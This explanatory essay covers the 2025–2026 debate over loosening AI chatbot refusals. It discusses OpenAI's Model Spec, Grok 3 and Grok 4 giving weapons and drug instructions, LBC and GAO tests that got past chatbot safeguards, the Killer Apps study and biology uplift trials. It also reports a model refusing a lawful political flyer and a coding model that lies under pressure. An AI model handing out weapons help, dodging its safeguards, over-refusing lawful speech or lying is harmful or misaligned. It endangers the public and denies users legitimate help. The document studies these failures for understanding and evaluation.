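# Safety advocates' warnings that loosening AI refusals invites misuse

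## How refusals work and what was loosened in 2025

An AI model refuses when it declines to answer all or part of a request. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, build refusals into their chatbots so that people cannot easily get help with making a weapon or harassing a former partner. During 2025 OpenAI narrowed the range of requests its models should decline, while Elon Musk's company xAI marketed its chatbot Grok as an unfiltered alternative. Safety researchers and advocacy groups warned that with fewer refusals, more people would misuse chatbots to get weapons information, harass others, manipulate the public and make deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people doing or saying things they did not. Others replied that chatbots already refused far too much, and that most of the people they turned away meant no harm.

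### Where a refusal comes from

A language model first learns from a lot of text, and at that stage it will continue almost any prompt. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, which makes it tend to decline certain requests. The company, or a business building on the model, also places standing instructions before each conversation, which the user normally does not see. Many companies add a classifier, a separate program that scans requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The company can also monitor accounts for patterns of abuse and ban the people using them. Together, these measures are the safeguards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the arrangement "defense in depth," with the model as one layer and monitoring and policy enforcement as others.

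Every layer can refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal, or let a harmful one through. This is mainly because a model has to judge a request by its wording, with little information about who sent it. A shopkeeper who asks how people shoplift and a thief posing as a shopkeeper send the same message. Training on examples also generalises in ways that developers do not foresee, so a model may lecture someone who asks about legal insider trading (insiders may trade their company's shares under certain rules) because the phrase resembles a crime. Some people also use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to provide what its safeguards are meant to withhold.

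Standing instructions are imprecise. A model told to avoid the subject of drugs may fail a patient asking about two prescriptions, but without that instruction it may help a dealer. A classifier makes the trade-off explicit because it gives each message a score and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that threshold catches more dangerous messages but also more innocent ones. Account monitoring can draw on a longer record of a user's activity, but it often acts after the model has answered. It can cause a thriller writer to lose an account and still miss someone who opens a new one every week.

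This invented example shows how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 chemistry questions, 100 of them from people who mean harm. A strict policy refuses 10% of the harmless questions and 90% of the harmful ones. A loose policy refuses 2% of the harmless questions and 70% of the harmful ones.

| Policy | Harmless answered | Harmless refused | Harmful answered | Harmful refused |
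|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 899,910 | 99,990 | 10 | 90 |
| Loose | 979,902 | 19,998 | 30 | 70 |

Loosening serves 79,992 more legitimate users and 20 more malicious ones. Advocates of refusals can truthfully report that harmful answers have tripled, and opponents that more than 99.9% of refusals under the strict policy hit people who meant no harm, but neither figure shows whether loosening does more good than harm. Since it serves about 4,000 more legitimate users for each additional malicious one, it does more good if the average answer to a malicious question does less than about 4,000 times as much damage as the average answer to a legitimate question does good. The damage may be close to zero for information on the first page of a search engine, but it could be enormous for a missing step in making a nerve agent.

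The example also assumes that everyone asks only once. If a malicious user could try five times, with the same independent chance of refusal each time, they would get through at least once 41% of the time under the strict policy and 83% under the loose one. The strict policy would still stop more malicious users than the loose one, but far fewer than 90% of them.

### The Model Spec of February 2025

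On 12 February 2025 OpenAI (2025) published a heavily revised Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The company ranks the document's rules by authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override a platform-level rule. A guideline, the weakest kind of rule, stops applying as soon as the context suggests that the user wants something else.

The phrase "intellectual freedom" drew attention. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the accompanying announcement, explains it as the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", however controversial the topic. One guideline is titled "No topic is off limits", and in it OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda". So a model should describe the Tiananmen Square massacre plainly and, on request, write the case that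 Stalin was a good leader. If a request is ambiguous and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should typically assume good intentions and comply. It should never quiz users about their motives to decide whether to refuse.

OpenAI kept its limits on dangerous instructions, which apply at platform level. A model must not give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, and OpenAI extends this to any step in creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model may describe methamphetamine in general terms but may not give a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations, even in answer to a historical question. The user's stated intent also matters. A model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb when asked, but it should decline if the user says they are buying the explosives,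 even though the formula is in any school textbook.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on AI safety, compared the old and new texts line by line in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025). He points out that OpenAI had earlier told its models not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity", while the new rule on obeying the law covers only engaging in it. The practical change is probably small, because a separate platform-level rule in the new text still forbids models to facilitate illicit behaviour.

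OpenAI said it made the revision to avoid paternalism, because it regards the assistant as a tool that should leave users free to reach their own conclusions, and because it considers the free exchange of information necessary for progress. It also argued, more practically, that a model should refuse to give shoplifting tips but should help a shopkeeper prevent theft, even though a thief could misuse the same answer. OpenAI concedes that this is "not ideal" but holds that withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. It treats such cases as human misuse, to be handled by action against the account, which shifts some of the work of preventing misuse from the model layer to the monitoring layer.

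Few safety critics seem to have objected to the text itself. Mowshowitz called most of the changes "clearly positive" but worried about the chain of command, which lets whoever controls the platform level rewrite every other rule. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had picked the wrong test for dangerous information, because whether an answer contains actionable steps matters less than whether it substantially enables the harm, or makes it easier, compared with a world in which every AI refused. This second test is better, and it is equivalent to *h* in the invented example, but it is much harder for a model to apply during a conversation.

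Other complaints were political. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, suspected the company of "trying to impress the new administration" with the timing and framing, though he admitted he had not read the full document, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions*. In TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, Eric Hal Schwartz doubted that a chatbot could be neutral, since choosing which context to include is an editorial decision. The warnings about misuse concerned other decisions: xAI's marketing of Grok, new rules in March 2025 that, TechCrunch reported, let ChatGPT make images of public figures, and OpenAI's April 2025 change on persuasion.

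### The plan for adult content

OpenAI said in the February Spec that many users wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "erotica for verified adults", planned for that December. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without such problems. Altman's slogan was to treat adults like adults. In *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, Nolan (2025) contrasted it with the scrutiny OpenAI already faced over its chatbot's effects on users.

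OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachment, some employees could not reconcile the project with the company's mission, and investors saw little profit relative to the risk. The system for predicting users' ages was wrong about roughly one user in ten, so it could admit children or shut out adults. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica remained in force.

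The Next Web reports that when engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenarios involving bestiality and incest, which the engineers found hard to filter out. This is a single episode, reported second-hand, but it suggests that a company that loosens refusals for one category of content may unintentionally loosen them for related categories.

### The case against broad refusals

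Complaints about over-refusal had been building for some time, and the loudest were political. David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk, all close to President Trump, had accused OpenAI of deliberate censorship. A widely shared post showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem praising Trump but writing one for Joe Biden. Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, recounts the episode. Altman called the bias a shortcoming that the company was working to fix. The article also includes a less partisan argument from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a platform may gain "too much moral authority" if its chatbot weighs costs and benefits before deciding whether to answer someone.

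The best measurement of political over-refusal so far comes from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, tested ten models from six companies in March of that year, using seven requests. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material justifying or depicting violence. The targets were leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions, five that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers repeated each request five times, always in English and from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses.

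| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the gap in the first row is statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once on the grounds that it could not critique him "or any other political leader", but produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Someone planning a lawful protest in Brisbane against the Chinese government would have had more trouble getting help than someone protesting against the British government.

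The Oversight Board does not claim to know why. The cause could be the training text, later tuning, deliberate restriction or a mixture. The researchers defined refusal broadly, counting even a flyer that was merely neutral. They also tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off, so the figures do not describe what users of a chat app would see. Even so, it is hard to name anyone these refusals protected. They are good evidence that models over-refuse political speech, but they do not show that refusals of weapons questions are too strict.

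### The warning as an argument

The advocates' warning is a chain of five links:

1. A company adopts a looser policy.
2. Its models refuse fewer requests.
3. Some of the additional answers are harmful output.
4. That output gives a wrongdoer uplift, meaning that the person can do more with the model than with a search engine, books or other tools.
5. The wrongdoer causes harm that would not otherwise have happened.

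A company's written policy does not fully determine what its models refuse. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or teach models something that contradicts it. Relaxing the wording may therefore have no immediate effect, and a company can also change how its models behave without revising the text.

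Whether fewer refusals mean more harmful output depends on which refusals disappear. Answering more questions about Tiananmen Square, for example, harms nobody. The Oversight Board found that eight of the ten models it tested refused more than 90% of requests involving violence. Some of those eight readily wrote political criticism, so a model that allows one kind of request won't necessarily allow the other. Grok 4 Fast fits the advocates' fear better, because it refused none of the requests for critical flyers and limericks and only 73% of those involving violence.

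OpenAI reasons about uplift much as its critics do. It allows its models to translate or summarise restricted material that a user has pasted in, reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little from this. The same reasoning would justify a refusal when the model would supply information the user could not find. Even with that information, the person would still need materials, skill and the will to act, and would have to avoid being stopped by others.

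## Grok and instructions for chemical weapons

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the week after OpenAI published its revised Model Spec. The chatbot had fewer guardrails than some of its competitors, Fortune (2025) reported, and Musk presented this as part of building a "maximally truth-seeking AI". xAI had no strict policy to relax. In January, users had already complained that Grok would explain how to make explosives at home. Grok is therefore a case of weak refusals more than of refusals withdrawn. It can show what people get from a permissive model, but not what changes when a company loosens a strict one.

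### The Grok 3 reports

The best-known complaint came from Linus Ekenstam, who co-founded a lead-generation software company and calls himself an "AI evangelist". According to VentureBeat, he wrote on X that Grok 3 had given him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for making chemical weapons and a list of suppliers, and that one compound could kill millions of people. He also said the model had drawn up plans to assassinate Musk and other well-known people. In a video quoted in The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’*, he said that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI to have it remove some of this material or temporarily switch off the model.

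Other users posted similar results, including instructions for illegal drugs, firearms and petrol bombs. One had used an easy jailbreak. Another said that Grok had gone on from nerve gas to a chemical weapon that it had invented and named.

xAI reacted quickly. Ekenstam reported that the company had added guardrails and that they seemed to be working at first contact, but that it was "still possible to work around some of it". At about the same time, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a new employee and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Critics disliked the contrast between a model that protected its owner's reputation and one that would discuss nerve gas. Both episodes also suggest that xAI could change what Grok declined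 within days, presumably without retraining it.

Nobody seems to have checked the chemistry. Ekenstam is not a weapons expert, and neither VentureBeat nor The Daily Dot mentions a chemist who read the instructions. Language models can write fluent procedures that do not work, and the weapon that Grok invented shows that length and confidence are little evidence of accuracy. A wrong recipe might waste a poisoner's time or injure the poisoner before anyone else. The reports are good evidence that Grok 3 failed to refuse, but they leave open whether its answers were of any use. Some of the coverage did not separate these two questions. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the episode as harm that has already happened. It lists death among the types of harm, although none of its summaries mentions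 anyone who died.

### The missing safety framework

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to adopt safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog, announced that ten of the sixteen, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

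xAI had met the February date with a draft. In it xAI (2025) promised an updated version "within three months" and said that it expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development". That wording left out Grok 3, which the company released the following week. It left out Grok 4 as well, because xAI (2025) disclosed in December that it had begun training both models in about September 2024.

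xAI's three-month deadline passed on 10 May without a final version of the framework. The Midas Project pointed out the lapse, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported it. The final framework came in August, more than three months late.

This criticism would stand even if Grok had refused every question about weapons, because a framework also gives outsiders a standard to apply. Without one, nobody outside xAI could tell whether Grok 3's answers broke the company's rules.

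### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Over the next two days an anonymous member of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, tested it and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails", as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported. The tester obtained instructions for nerve agents, fentanyl and growing plague bacteria, as well as extremist propaganda and a suicide method, and said that none of this had taken a sophisticated jailbreak. In its visible reasoning the model often identified a request as dangerous or illegal and then answered anyway. It had apparently learned to recognise such requests without learning to decline them.

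These tests share a weakness with Ekenstam's, which is that the tester did not check whether the instructions would work. The tester also conceded that the answer about nuclear weapons was not very actionable. The tests are more informative than Ekenstam's about the safeguards, because they covered several subjects and the tester followed up. By 15 July xAI had added simple keyword filters that blocked some questions, but the tester said they stopped none of the approaches that had already worked.

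Researchers at two competitors objected instead that xAI had published no system card for Grok 4, the report in which a company explains how it tested a model and what risks it found. Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised the omission, while acknowledging that he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless", according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Marks admitted that Google and OpenAI had released models before their system cards were ready, but argued that they at least assessed safety before release and documented their findings. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

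Barak and Marks worked for companies that stood to gain if xAI looked bad, and Hendrycks had a reason to defend it. Those interests hardly matter to the complaint about the missing card, since anyone could see that there was none. xAI had also promised in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Marks's further claim that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release is weaker, because Marks had no inside knowledge and Hendrycks denied it. xAI could have settled that dispute by publishing its results. Even those would have answered only part of the criticism, because testing what a model could tell a poisoner does not show whether it would refuse.

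### The "brand safety" objection

Some of the people most worried about AI thought the complaint was a distraction. In the discussion of the LessWrong tests, one commenter asked critics to stop confusing the causes of existential risk (the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity) with "brand safety" (keeping a product from embarrassing its maker). The commenter argued that any language model can produce hideous text before developers train it to behave, and that this training does not reduce the model's capability, which mostly determines whether it could ever overpower people. The commenter guessed that refusal training does slight harm, because developers hope to use AI models to supervise other AI models, and a model that never refuses might be better at the job. But the effect could go either way, and the commenter thought it was small compared with the effect of making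 models bigger.

One reply was that Grok's answers are evidence about xAI, because a company that lets its chatbot explain nerve gas is probably careless about other dangers too. The commenter answered that skipping a precaution that does nothing is not negligent. xAI made a better reply possible in August, when it described its defences. It said that Grok 4 has strong knowledge of biology and chemistry, and that safeguards, rather than ignorance, keep it from helping with weapons. The commenter could still dismiss those safeguards as theatre, but xAI says it relies on them, so if they do not work, it has failed at a basic protection.

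The objection is valid against anyone who takes Grok's answers as a sign that AI will escape human control, but it is much weaker against the warning that people will misuse AI. A model's capability limits how much help a person could get from it, and its refusals affect how much they do get, so weak refusals become more dangerous as models improve. The tester mostly agreed with the commenter about existential risk and was more concerned about suicidal users, whom even common, simple instructions could harm.

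### What xAI promised

The framework that xAI (2025) issued on 20 August 2025 sets out a "basic refusal policy", under which the company trains and instructs Grok to decline requests that show "clear intent" to commit a crime that could severely harm others. Someone who asks about a poison without mentioning a victim shows no such intent, so Grok would answer many such questions under this rule alone. xAI therefore added classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. These scan conversations for five critical steps in developing such weapons, from planning to laboratory methods, and return a brief refusal when they find a match. xAI chose the steps with outside specialists, including the research organisations RAND and SecureBio. It relied on the basic refusal policy against cyberattacks because outside tests had found Grok less capable than a human professional.

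xAI allowed itself two exceptions. Grok might answer vetted users such as safety auditors, and it might answer anyone if the information was "readily and easily available", for instance through an internet search. The second exception resembles OpenAI's reasoning about text that a user has already pasted in, but it is looser. A person who could find twenty scattered pages has not yet found them, sorted them or understood them. xAI recognised this danger in the same document, where it warned that models could "help automate knowledge compilation" for people trying to develop weapons.

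The company also required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test set before release. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, a user would need 14 attempts for a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. The real odds could be much better or worse for the user, because a model may always answer the same few questions and refuse the rest.

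Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, criticized the framework in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI had not specified whether the 1-in-20 limit applied to jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman argued that a low rate on a fixed list of questions gives little protection, since a user who finds one reliable jailbreak can keep using it. He said xAI should have had people attack the safeguards and planned how to detect and close new jailbreaks. The company reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful questions. Yet about a week after the framework appeared, Stein-Perlman found that the model still answered a direct request about a nerve agent, though it soon stopped. xAI's low figures may be the result of unrealistic test questions, such as ones that announced a harmful purpose.

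Stein-Perlman considered misuse the lesser problem and mostly criticized xAI's plans for keeping control of its models. As part of those plans, the company had set a second limit, that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. These may be fair reasons, but the framework made no exception for them. If xAI could waive that limit within days, its 1-in-20 limit on weapons questions is not much of a guarantee either.

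The *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly found no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index. In July 2026, it gave xAI an F overall and ranked it seventh of nine companies, down from fourth in the previous edition.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and xAI (2026) introduced a new framework on 30 June. The December 2025 edition, written to comply with a California law, had kept the August wording on refusals and both numerical limits, so the changes below date from June.

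| | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok declines requests showing clear intent to engage in | Crime that risks severe harm to others | "Criminal or dual-use activity" |
| Share of restricted questions Grok may answer | Under 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Exceptions for vetted users and easily found information | Yes | Removed |
| Named tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Four | None |

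"Dual-use" describes anything with both peaceful and harmful applications, which includes much of ordinary chemistry. If xAI applied the new wording literally, Grok would refuse to help pharmacologists and fertiliser makers. The company presumably does not intend that, and it still reserves the option to give trusted parties a fuller version of its models. The new rule is stricter as written than the old one, but harder to check. xAI now requires safety evaluations before public release and requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", but outsiders can no longer compare a result with a published limit. xAI also now acknowledges that frontier models can give cyberattackers "meaningful uplift", and it lists moderation filters and monitoring alongside refusals.

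### The LBC test

When the British radio station LBC tested Grok in January 2026, xAI's framework already called for filters on chemical and biological weapons. Henrys reports in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* that the chatbot explained how to make ricin, chlorine gas and nitrogen mustard, and gave information on weaponising anthrax. It identified some details as off limits and tried to steer the conversation towards safer topics, but LBC got past this easily, and the process took less than five minutes. Other popular chatbots' safeguards prevented LBC from replicating the results.

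That comparison makes the test more useful than the Grok 3 reports, because it suggests that the weakness was specific to xAI and that other companies had found a way to avoid it. Henrys does not name the other chatbots or give the number of attempts, so the size of the difference is unclear. LBC also consulted experts, who confirmed that the guidance on ricin could cause serious harm, including by accidentally poisoning the person following it. Henrys does not report a similar assessment of the other substances.

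The British government called the findings "deeply concerning" and raised them with xAI, which was already in trouble over sexualised images that Grok had made of women. The company sent LBC an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

The weapons specialists disagreed about how much the answers mattered. Lennie Phillips of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had investigated the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons for the international body that enforces the ban on them. Phillips thought Grok took "the mystery" out of laboratory work for people who had assumed they would need special facilities, equipment or chemicals. It also gave them information about how would-be poisoners get caught. In Phillips's view, this increases the number of people who might use chemical weapons and makes them harder to stop.

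James Milnes, a former specialist in such weapons at the Ministry of Defence and NATO, replied that most of the knowledge has been in open literature and online for years, and that a lack of intent, access to materials or practical competence holds people back. He said AI can speed up learning, but "it does not replace real capability".

Alexander Ghionis, who studies AI and chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, described an effect that could support either of them. A fluent, confident answer makes a difficult project seem more achievable than it is, so people's sense of what is feasible can rise much faster than their ability. This may be what Phillips was describing when talking about people who had thought they needed a laboratory. If Ghionis is right, Grok could lead more people to try without making many of them competent. Most would fail, but a failed attempt can still poison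 the person making it or a neighbour.

Milnes's argument is stronger on recipes, which matter little to someone who lacks the skill to follow them, than on evading detection. One obstacle he relies on is the difficulty of getting materials, which exists partly because suspicious purchases attract attention. Advice on avoiding that attention would make materials easier to get, even if every recipe were already in a library. Although Milnes thought the uplift was low, he, like Phillips, wanted governments to impose legal duties on technology companies, and he thought the companies should build safety into the design, testing and monitoring of their products.

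## Whether refusals prevent attacks

The specialists LBC consulted disagreed about how much Grok's answers would help a real poisoner, and they judged only a few answers from one chatbot. Other researchers have since tested many more chatbots, and some have measured how much better people do with AI than without it.

### The Killer Apps study

The most widely reported test is *Killer Apps*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published with CNN in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They included clues such as racist or antisemitic remarks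 to give the chatbots some reason to be suspicious.

AI Productivity's *Study* reported that the chatbots gave actionable help in 75.8% of 720 responses and refused outright in 18.9%. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. ChatGPT helped more than half the time, and once gave campus maps to a supposed school shooter. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, which it did in 76% of responses.

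Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the researchers divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72, and Perplexity and Meta AI differ by two answers. The gap between those two and Claude is far too large to be luck. All ten companies' chatbots received the same requests, so a high rate of help is avoidable. Some of the spread may reflect the type of product more than any policy on violence, since Perplexity is mainly a search tool and finding maps is part of its normal use. The researchers did not measure the drawbacks of refusing more, such as Claude's refusal to write the Oversight Board's flyers against Xi Jinping.

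The researchers did not test Grok, whose maker advertised its lack of filters, or compare models from before and after OpenAI's 2025 changes. They also counted help without checking whether it made any difference. A campus map, for example, is usually on the university's own website. If the user really is a wavering teenager, whether a chatbot discourages them may matter more than whether it provides a map. A search engine would not try to dissuade them, but it also would not tell them "Happy (and safe) shooting!", as DeepSeek did.

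### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested fewer chatbots but tested them much more intensively. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. They did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

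At first, every chatbot's safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got around them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan with a target and a method in under 12 hours.

GAO checked the plans much more carefully than anyone seems to have checked the Grok 3 recipes. Its investigators visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the attack on the grid would have an effect. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) also mentions mistakes, including misplaced roads in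 one plan and, in another, walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

The investigators tested each chatbot only once, so they could not say how often the safeguards fail. Still, if their approach worked only half the time, they would have had a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding with all four. The safeguards were probably weak against testers this patient and skilled, but GAO did not find out how well they would work against a typical angry amateur.

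The refusals did have some effect. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, said in a GAO video interview that the agency had discussed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with one company, FedScoop reported. About a third had produced harmless answers and another third refusals, while others had led the model to suggest something less harmful. A user who receives about 100 refusals while planning one attack should be easy to notice, so refusals can help companies monitor accounts even when the user eventually gets the information. In these tests, the monitoring came too late or not at all. One company locked the account after its chatbot had already given the answers, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account,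 which it considers lower risk and moderates differently, though an attacker could presumably buy one too.

GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but it worried that the chatbots had assembled it into workable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The companies objected that GAO had no control group of similar testers using only a search engine. Without one, it is unclear how much time the chatbots saved. If they saved as much as GAO believes, that matters even though every fact was already public, because long preparation gives a plotter time to lose interest and other people time to notice.

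GAO also got past the safeguards of all four chatbots, and the objection does not affect that finding. Anthropic said it could not verify the results but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

### Trials with a control group

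An uplift trial provides the comparison that GAO lacked. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to do the same tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be about equally able, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference in their results.

Most of these trials concern biology, because a successful biological attack could kill so many people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, covers two early trials, by OpenAI and RAND, and two from 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the number of teams in RAND's trial and the date of the models it used.

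| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using GPT-4 | 100 people | Questions about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND, using models from 2023 | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference in how viable the plans were |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
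| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

The laboratory trial is the largest of its kind. The research group Active Site ran it in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before the researchers divided them into groups, in how to use AI models. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

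Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it does count against a very large effect.

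The AI group did slightly better on other measures. About 69% of them managed to grow cells, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group reached each step in all but one case. When they combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it could have hurt, and it almost certainly did not triple anyone's chances. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

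This was a surprisingly small effect for models that did so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting in their own specialties, according to a reflection by one of the people who ran the trial, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to handle a flask.

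Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a less reassuring explanation. They read the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given bad advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. If errors were a large part of the reason for the trial's result, repeating it with current models might show considerably more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent such misuse and helped xAI design its filters, so its staff are not neutral about how worried people should be. But they are right that a 2025 trial is weak evidence about late-2026 models.

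The computer-based trial points the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The researchers randomised only the 47 participants with scientific backgrounds, assigning each to one condition, while ten without such backgrounds alternated between the two.

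The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. The novices evidently didn't make full use of the models' help, and a model that does more of the work itself would depend less on their skill. But people still have to do the physical work, where the measured uplift is much smaller.

Neither trial shows directly what refusals achieve, because neither compared a strict model with a permissive one. That would take three groups: one with only the internet, one with a model that refuses, and one with the same model after its developers switched off its safeguards. Suppose 5% of the first group, 8% of the second and 15% of the third succeed. The model could then add ten percentage points to a novice's chances, and its safeguards would remove seven of those points. If the third group did no better than the first, refusals would have nothing to prevent. The laboratory trial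 came fairly close to comparing the first and third groups, because its models ran without classifiers, and it found little for safeguards to stop in mid-2025. The computer-based trial found much more for them to stop, but 89.6% of its participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Refusals could be valuable in that kind of work, but the existing ones stopped little.

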